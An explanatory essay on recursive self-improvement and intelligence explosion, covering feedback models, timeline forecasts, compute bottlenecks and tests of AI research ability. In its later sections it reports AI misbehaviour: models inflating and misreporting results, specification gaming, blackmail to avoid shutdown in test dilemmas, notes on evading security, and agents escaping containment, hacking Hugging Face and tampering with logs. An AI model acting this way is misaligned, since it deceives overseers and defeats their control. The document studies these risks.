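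Companies also learn from each other. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 on its own, and each also picks up 0.5 from its rival's advances, the pair together has 1.1. The industry could then sustain an explosion even though neither company could do so by itself. Estimates of r for a single company would leave out this effect.

### A threshold on the capability index

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it easier to check. In their version, AI could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1. The second is how strongly the index responds to software efficiency, which they put at 6.5, or about 15 points for every tenfold gain in efficiency. The third is how much a one-point rise in the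 index adds to research productivity, which has to be at least 15% for the product to reach 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so an advance of ten points produces only about six more through the loop. By this estimate, the loop was helping but could not sustain an acceleration by itself. They published the estimate in September 2026, describe it as a rough calculation, and note that the 9% has been rising.

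Their richer models include factors that strengthen the loop and factors that weaken it. Better AI earns money that buys more chips, so the full loop is stronger than the loop through software alone. But AI may improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that part eventually needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Growth would speed up for a while, which could look like the start of an explosion. The acceleration might also be limited to the skills that AI research needs, such as optimising code, while other abilities improved at their old pace.

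### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

The argument changed in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued the next day that this result implies far more than it seems to.

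If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve at more than twice their old rate to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in methods at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it comes from AI. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding new methods, which means that progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore be working 4 to 9 times as fast.

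Cotra adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress would use up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace would take more labour. This brings her estimate to about tenfold uplift. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report informally. Tenfold uplift is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside.

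Cotra's forecast assumes that each further year's worth of progress doubles the pace again. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes her reasoning that about a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace of AI development to roughly doubling it. At the doubled pace, the next year's worth takes six months. If that doubles the pace again, the one after takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. If this continues, the intervals add up to one year. On what she calls a naive extrapolation, "extreme superintelligence" would arrive within that year. She doesn't expect infinite capabilities, because software efficiency has a ceiling, but she thinks that ceiling is very far above today's level.

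Cotra herself states the main conditions on the forecast. It takes METR's estimate at face value and assumes that acceleration from AI is smooth, and she had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The forecast depends most on the assumption of smooth acceleration. It has each further year's worth of progress doubling the pace, which is equivalent to r being above 1 and staying there, and the evidence for this is a single doubling.

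With Google DeepMind's figures for the growth of methods, chips and spending, and Cotra's square-root rule, doubling the overall pace takes about a tenfold uplift in labour. A fourfold pace takes nearly 60-fold, and an eightfold pace about 270-fold. These figures don't allow for ideas getting harder to find. To match the extrapolation, researchers would have to go from 10 times their old speed to 60 times within six months, and to 270 times three months later. AI that only helps researchers cannot plausibly achieve that, but AI that replaces them might. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of them, while such companies now employ thousands. The naive extrapolation therefore depends on full automation arriving within months.

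AI may also account for less of the current acceleration than METR guessed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also have bought them more compute for experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration is then below half, not about 80% as METR had guessed. If AI alone had made progress only 1.5 times as fast, a roughly fourfold uplift would be enough to explain it. The loop could still compound, but it would start from a lower point.

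### A one-off speed-up and one that compounds

Suppose a milestone was ten years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace only once, the milestone is five years away. If the pace doubles again after every year's worth of progress, as in Cotra's extrapolation, the milestone is just under one year away. Unlike a one-off speed-up, which divides every waiting time by the same number, a compounding one makes distant milestones arrive close together, so the date of superintelligence hardly depends on how much harder it is to reach than automated research.

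Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come soon, since AI is both better at research than he had thought and improving faster, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. For that acceleration to happen, more capable AI must yield more research labour, more labour must yield more effective research, and more research must yield more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he did before. He has changed his mind less about the link from labour to effective research, because a shortage of compute for experiments might still slow research later.

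The forecasts from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario made the idea of an intelligence explosion widely known, show how much can follow without any compounding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. That is a demanding version of Cotra's parity milestone, and people could still be speeding the work up when it arrives. The methods behind the forecast give these dates:

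| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulation model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
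| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's effect on the pace of AI development does not grow any further, and it still points to 2027. All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher that year unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use data from one company over one unusual year. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out why it was wrong. Less than a year earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the expected date for fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous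 model. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz recounts. These forecasts were mostly too low or too late, which is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but also a reason to doubt any forecast that names a month.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In a statement that Häggström quotes, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and thinks it more likely than not within three. Earlier in 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, because automated research would produce a great deal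 of progress in a single year.

These dates leave open when the world outside the AI companies would change. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests asking how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries or spacecraft, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all of science's intellectual work. On a fast view, the software loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and centuries of technological progress follow in months or less. On a slow view, the loop gets going only when AI also automates factories and chip production, so the same change takes several years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect science to speed up only slightly or merely keep its old pace.

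Forecasters sometimes disagree less than their dates suggest. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion will lead to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he expects the loop to be slow, but he still gives the same outcome before 2029 a chance of about 20%.

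## The view that experiments, compute and research judgement would hold it back

People who expect recursive self-improvement to be slow usually accept that AI will take over much of AI research, but they doubt that the extra labour would speed research up for long. Researchers need chips to run experiments, data to train models, and judgement about which ideas to use them on. A company could multiply its AI workforce many times over while all three stayed scarce.

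Many AI researchers share this doubt. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, although only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

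### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC reasoning tests, set out the best-known version of the case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings, whereas Good had treated it as a property of one machine, which could use it to build a more intelligent one. An exceptional brain raised without language or schooling would achieve little, because most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in books, tools, institutions and other people. Billions of human brains have existed, he points out, and none has designed a mind greater than itself. He thinks only a civilisation could do that, and that an AI would depend on its surroundings as people do.

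Chollet also argues that self-improving systems already exist and don't improve explosively. Science produces computers, instruments and statistical methods that make scientists more productive, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he judges that progress has been roughly steady. Whenever one part of the system improves, another part limits progress. Discoveries get harder to make, larger fields spend more of their effort on communication, and newcomers need longer to learn what others already know.

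The argument about brains has little force against the loop that AI companies are building, because thousands of copies of a model sharing tools, records and a data centre are closer to a civilisation than to a lone genius. The argument about science is harder to dismiss, but it needs to be quantified. The growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and central estimates for AI software mostly put the feedback parameter r at 1 or above. AIs doing research would also avoid some of the friction that Chollet describes, since a new copy of a model needs no schooling. His claim that something else would become the limit still stands, and the possible limits have become clearer since 2017.

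### Normal technology and Amdahl's law

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as large language models, developing products and adopting them, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage. A better model changes a hospital only after someone has built a product for hospitals, the hospital has bought it and the staff have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and consider superintelligence, as it is usually conceived, incoherent.

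Many of these speed limits apply outside the AI companies, so they would slow the effects of a loop more than the loop itself. In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they turn to the loop and invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

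1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Making 80% of research a hundred times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 4.8, and no further gain on that 80% can take the total past 5. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people rarely see bottlenecks coming. Few in the industry thought about power supplies for data centres until companies had begun to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

The same formula can also support the opposite view. If AI later takes over half of the remaining 20%, the ceiling doubles from 5 to 10. The argument therefore depends on AI remaining unable to do some part of research, and on how long that lasts.

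### Ten times the labour, the same compute

Economists describe the problem in terms of complementary inputs, where having more of one makes the others more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies this idea to AI and argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. For an AI company, the obvious candidate is compute for experiments, because chips are harder to copy than AI researchers.

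Suppose a company's research labour rises tenfold while its compute for experiments stays the same, and both had equal weight at the start. The standard formula for research output is

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is labour and K is compute, both set to 1 before the change. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √L × √K, the Cobb–Douglas form, and ten times the labour multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. At σ = 0.5 it multiplies output by 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. At σ = 0 research needs labour and compute in fixed proportion, so the extra labour adds no output.

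| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An elasticity of 0.5 is the same as Amdahl's law for researchers who spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. At 0.8, compute still sets a limit, but one so high that a company could speed up a great deal before it mattered. The claim that compute will limit the loop is therefore of little use without an estimate of how strongly.

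Complementarity would also weaken the loop over time. With Cobb–Douglas, 1% more labour always adds 0.5% to output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same increase adds 0.5% at first but only 0.09% once labour has grown tenfold. If nothing else changed, an r of 1.2 would by then have fallen to about 0.2, and the explosion would have ended.

Running AI researchers uses chips that could have run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They also discuss limits on data, funding and political support. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress in methods is really progress in data, and filtering bad text out of the training data probably gives only a one-time gain. The economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding larger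 investments in AI research. Political opposition can limit compute directly, and local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why the question needs experiments

Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists who worked with Cunningham, tried to find out in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using figures on labour and compute at four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated that the two substitute easily under one version of their model, but are complements under another that allowed for experiments growing along with frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

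Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models, so the company evidently valued experiments highly. But spending indicates how much an input matters at current quantities, and an intelligence explosion would change those quantities drastically.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because it is compatible with easy substitution and a modest uplift or with harder substitution and a larger one. The twelvefold uplift that staff there report would speed up progress in methods 3.5 times under Cobb–Douglas and 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.5. Cotra's estimate of two to three times lies between the two. If the staff overestimate the help they get and the true uplift is sixfold, Cobb–Douglas gives 2.4 times, which is within Cotra's range.

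Staff numbers at the leading companies have risen two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so researchers can't separate their effects using past data. No company has multiplied its research labour by ten while freezing its compute, which is the situation the theory is about. In a 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill therefore called for trials.

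Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. That would be expensive, so they propose two cheaper versions, either using AI labour in place of people or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey of managers would probably reveal little. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.41 under Cobb–Douglas and by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, and no manager could guess the difference. The two cases are only easy to tell apart when the change is large. A tenfold rise in labour, for example, multiplies output by 3.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Agents make a tenfold rise affordable, so a trial with AI labour looks the most promising, although its results would reflect the quality of the agents as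 well as the scarcity of compute.

### Research without a score

Scarce compute makes judgement more valuable, because a team that can run only a few experiments has to choose them well. Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

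Epoch AI tested the whole process in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Epoch AI judged these techniques against a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper.

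Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline, and Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a more generous measure that ignores how much its technique slowed training. Sol also seems to have borrowed from earlier methods.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Their working notes show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the benefit of delegating the work.

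The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but neither model fully solved the task. Owen and Bye conclude that AI still has difficulty both coming up with ideas and executing them.

The test used only one human method, a published success. Most human attempts at a new training method fail too. The results show the models fell well short of a good paper, but not how they would compare with an ordinary researcher given the same chips and instructions.

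Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and gave agents no numerical measure to improve. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results from 1, a strong reject, to 6, a strong accept. The agent's paper on personas scored 2 and its other paper scored 1.

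The agents were good at the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Their first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but they went wrong after that. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested several detectors, mostly on artificial data, and when they failed, it argued that no detector of that kind could work.

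In the agents' own review process, AI reviewers criticised the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

When one question was rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the agent failed in much the same way. An agent based on GPT-5 also did so in an earlier and larger test, *ResearchGym* (2026), which withheld the methods of published papers and had the agent try to beat the existing alternatives. It succeeded in one of 15 attempts, and its failings included impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

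The study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions, and its graders knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the grades were far below the threshold, and the agents' own reviewers had found many of the same faults. It is less certain why they failed, since the collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on their first conclusions.

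Epoch AI has also graded models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models earned about two-thirds of the available marks. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

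### Goals with a score

AI does far better at research when a number measures success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Agents also outperformed people in Anthropic's earlier project on whether weak models can supervise strong ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating "this kind of research is already practical".

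When a task has a score, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying hundreds of ideas, most of them bad, and keeping whichever does best. Developers can also use the score for reinforcement learning. An open-ended project offers neither advantage. When an experiment gives a disappointing result, somebody has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small to tell, and trying more ideas doesn't answer that question.

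Scores can also be misleading. In Epoch AI's test, both models used random variation to raise their scores. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Fable 5 was the best of three models in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, and that it was also good at exploiting gaps in the rules. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, some lasting up to eight days. The company is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would work in real model training.

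The main dispute is probably over how far scored research could advance recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to make AI systems faster and cheaper but not to produce explosive progress in all areas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of network. Some of the easily checked gains are also tightly limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

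But Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in methods to many small changes, and agents are good at finding small changes with measurable effects. If they are right, a company could greatly speed up its progress without an AI that could write a first-rate paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

### Choosing between proposals

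In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested research judgement on its own by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

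However, Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Anthropic also says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

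The two kinds of result can both be right. Most decisions in a research project are small, such as which setting to try next, and their consequences appear within hours. Choosing a whole project is much rarer, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A count of decisions gives both the same weight. People were still making the larger choices on 30 November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

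### Cheaper experiments, better choices and newer models

People who expect an intelligence explosion object that the number of experiments a company can run depends only partly on its chips. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also halves the compute needed to test ideas on models of that ability. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), and adds that abundant AI labour could get more out of small experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 1.8 when the number of experiments is fixed, but by 3.3 if each chip can run twice as many.

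The reply is sound but limited, and it means that no fixed ceiling in the table can be taken literally. Results from small experiments don't always carry over to large models, which weakens the reply. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it unclear whether companies need more compute for experiments as their training runs grow. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, better methods will free up less compute than Davidson hopes.

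Choosing experiments better would have the same effect as buying more chips. If half of a company's experiments teach it nothing and AI could identify them in advance, the company could run twice as many useful ones. Combined with the halved cost, this would raise output 5.7 times in the same example. But this reply depends on the ability at which AI did worst in the tests. An agent that abandons good ideas after poor experiments wastes compute and makes the shortage worse. There is still plenty of room to improve on human judgement. People agree with the expert labels in *TASTE* only about three-quarters of the time, so a company that relies on human judgement probably wastes many experiments too.

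The other reply is that the tested models already have successors. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and report that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. The best score on Epoch AI's everyday work tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks.

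Outsiders may also be testing weaker AI researchers than the companies use. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test. A company's own staff might get better results from an unrestricted model.

These gains make it unwise to treat any of the failures as permanent. So far, the gains have not extended to choosing between proposals, where newer models did no better on *TASTE* than older ones. *TASTE* is a single test with 92 questions, but it measures the ability that a fully automated laboratory would need most.

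Mowshowitz reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no strong diminishing returns and nothing that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence that the acceleration will not stop at its present level, at least at Anthropic (Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October). It is weaker evidence about a fully automated company, because a bottleneck that has little effect now could have a large one when there is far more labour. With an elasticity of 0.8, ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.7, compared with 3.2 under Cobb–Douglas. With a thousand times the labour, output is only about a quarter of the Cobb–Douglas figure.

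## The view that fast self-improvement endangers humanity

How fast AI improves itself is a separate question from how dangerous it is. A shortage of chips might end an intelligence explosion early and still leave the world with AI that people cannot control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no realistic way to regain influence over the long-term future. Extinction is the hardest to argue for, because people live in many places and some would probably survive even an unprecedented disaster. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster if people gradually handed over their decisions to AI. The argument from self-improvement is mainly about losing control, which could lead to any of these outcomes.

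### The argument in five premises

1. AI comes to do most AI research.
2. Progress then becomes too fast for people to find and correct faults in new systems.
3. Some of those faults lie in the systems' goals, and they pass to successors or grow.
4. The resulting systems can overpower human control.
5. Nobody stops the process in time.

The stronger forms of RSI meet the first premise by definition. An accelerating loop also makes it more likely that progress will outpace efforts to correct problems and that the resulting systems will be very powerful. However, correction might speed up too, and power depends on access to money, machines and people as well as on intelligence. RSI implies almost nothing about a system's goals. A faster loop reaches the same result sooner, but speed alone doesn't make a system hostile or careless. Whether anyone would step in depends on companies and governments.

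The argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile. More resources, continued operation and freedom of action are useful for almost any objective, so a system could resist control because control interferes with its task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power, and that evidence for one step of such an argument isn't evidence for the next.

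Because all five premises have to be true, modest doubts about each make the conclusion much less likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33%. At 63% each, the result is about 10%, and at 40% each, it is about 1%. These figures leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse.

### Less time to find and fix faults

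To correct a fault in a model, somebody has to notice the odd behaviour, trace its cause, change the training and check that the change worked. Suppose this takes three months and a new model appears every six. The correction is then ready before the next model. If development becomes ten times as fast and correction doesn't, a new model appears every 18 days, and five more appear in the time it takes to correct the first.

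Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in AI research lose the expertise to fix problems as well as the opportunity to spot them. One of the main ways to spot problems today is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

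Outside the companies, faster AI would help attackers and defenders unequally. In computer security, both the attack and the repair are largely digital, so defence might keep up. Biology is less favourable to defenders. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

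### How a flaw could pass to the next model

An AI that writes training data, designs practice tasks or scores answers helps shape its successor's goals, and it could pass on a flaw unintentionally. If a model inclined to flattery scores the next model's answers, flattering answers will tend to score higher. Chan and colleagues also consider the possibility that a misaligned system deliberately "poisons" its successors.

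Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, relays one reported hint of communication between generations of AI models. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that an OpenAI model left notes describing how future versions could get around the company's internal security measures. Even if the report is accurate, such notes would give a successor information rather than new goals.

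Better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, although the data never mentioned it. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so it is a bigger worry for successive versions of one model than for a successor trained from scratch.

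A simple formula shows what would make a flaw fade or grow:

size of the flaw in the next model = g × (1 − c) × its size in this one

Here g is how strongly the flaw would pass to the next model if nobody intervened, and c is the share of the flaw that checks remove. With invented values of 1.5 for g and 50% for c, the flaw shrinks by a quarter with each generation and is almost gone after ten. If faster releases reduce c to 20%, the flaw grows by a fifth with each generation and is about six times its original size after ten. Speed affects the outcome by lowering c, while g depends on how models train other models. Nobody knows either number for the goals of a frontier model.

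The best reason to expect trouble is that poor ability is easier to detect than wrong goals. When a model is bad at research, its experiments fail, and it or its developers can learn from the failures. But a model with a slightly wrong goal may still score well on everything anyone measures. Each round of self-improvement then selects for ability, but it selects for good goals only as far as somebody can test them.

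### Whether alignment training carries over

Checks can remove a flaw only if alignment training changes how a model behaves in situations that weren't in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They used older Claude models that were originally trained before the tests became public.

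Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test in which the AI behaved well. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These looked much less like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much training on imitation test cases. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

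Teaching a model reasons and character changed its behaviour well beyond the training examples, which is evidence against the assumption that flaws must persist. The obvious remedy, training on cases that imitated the test, improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. A company relying on the score would have thought its model much safer than it was. An automated laboratory that improves whatever it can measure would be especially prone to this mistake.

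Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem". In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can receive identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Developers can use this to improve alignment, but an AI that writes such documents could also influence what its successor learns from later alignment training.

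Lindsey's update, published on 3 December, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up disallowed actions. The update explains a team's priorities and is not a controlled experiment, but it draws on newer models than *Teaching Claude Why* does. The two accounts are compatible, since alignment training can carry over even though nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

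### Overpowering control, and failing to stop

No AI has come close to overpowering human control in general, but AI agents have evaded the control of a particular company. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on security tests, supposedly isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Schlak reports that no one discovered the break-in for several days.

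The incident shows that agents can coordinate and escape weak containment, but not that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might keep running on outside computers in networks that are hard to remove. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but disabling a whole society's ability to respond would be a far larger task.

Competition is the main reason to think that nobody would stop in time. Suppose a company halts for two months to investigate a suspected flaw. A rival would gain two months' worth of progress at the old pace, but 20 months' worth at ten times that pace. The company therefore falls further behind by pausing when a pause is most needed. Companies can still choose to accept that disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in 2026.

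### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

Even if every AI does exactly what its owners want, an intelligence explosion could give one group a dangerous advantage over everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. They cite an estimate that openly available models trail the leading closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate, unless rivals also sped up or copied the leader's methods.

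A state could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. People who want to seize power within a country have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. If AI did the jobs of those soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to agree. Privileged or secret access to the best systems would also help a company or faction manipulate the officials who are supposed to restrain it.

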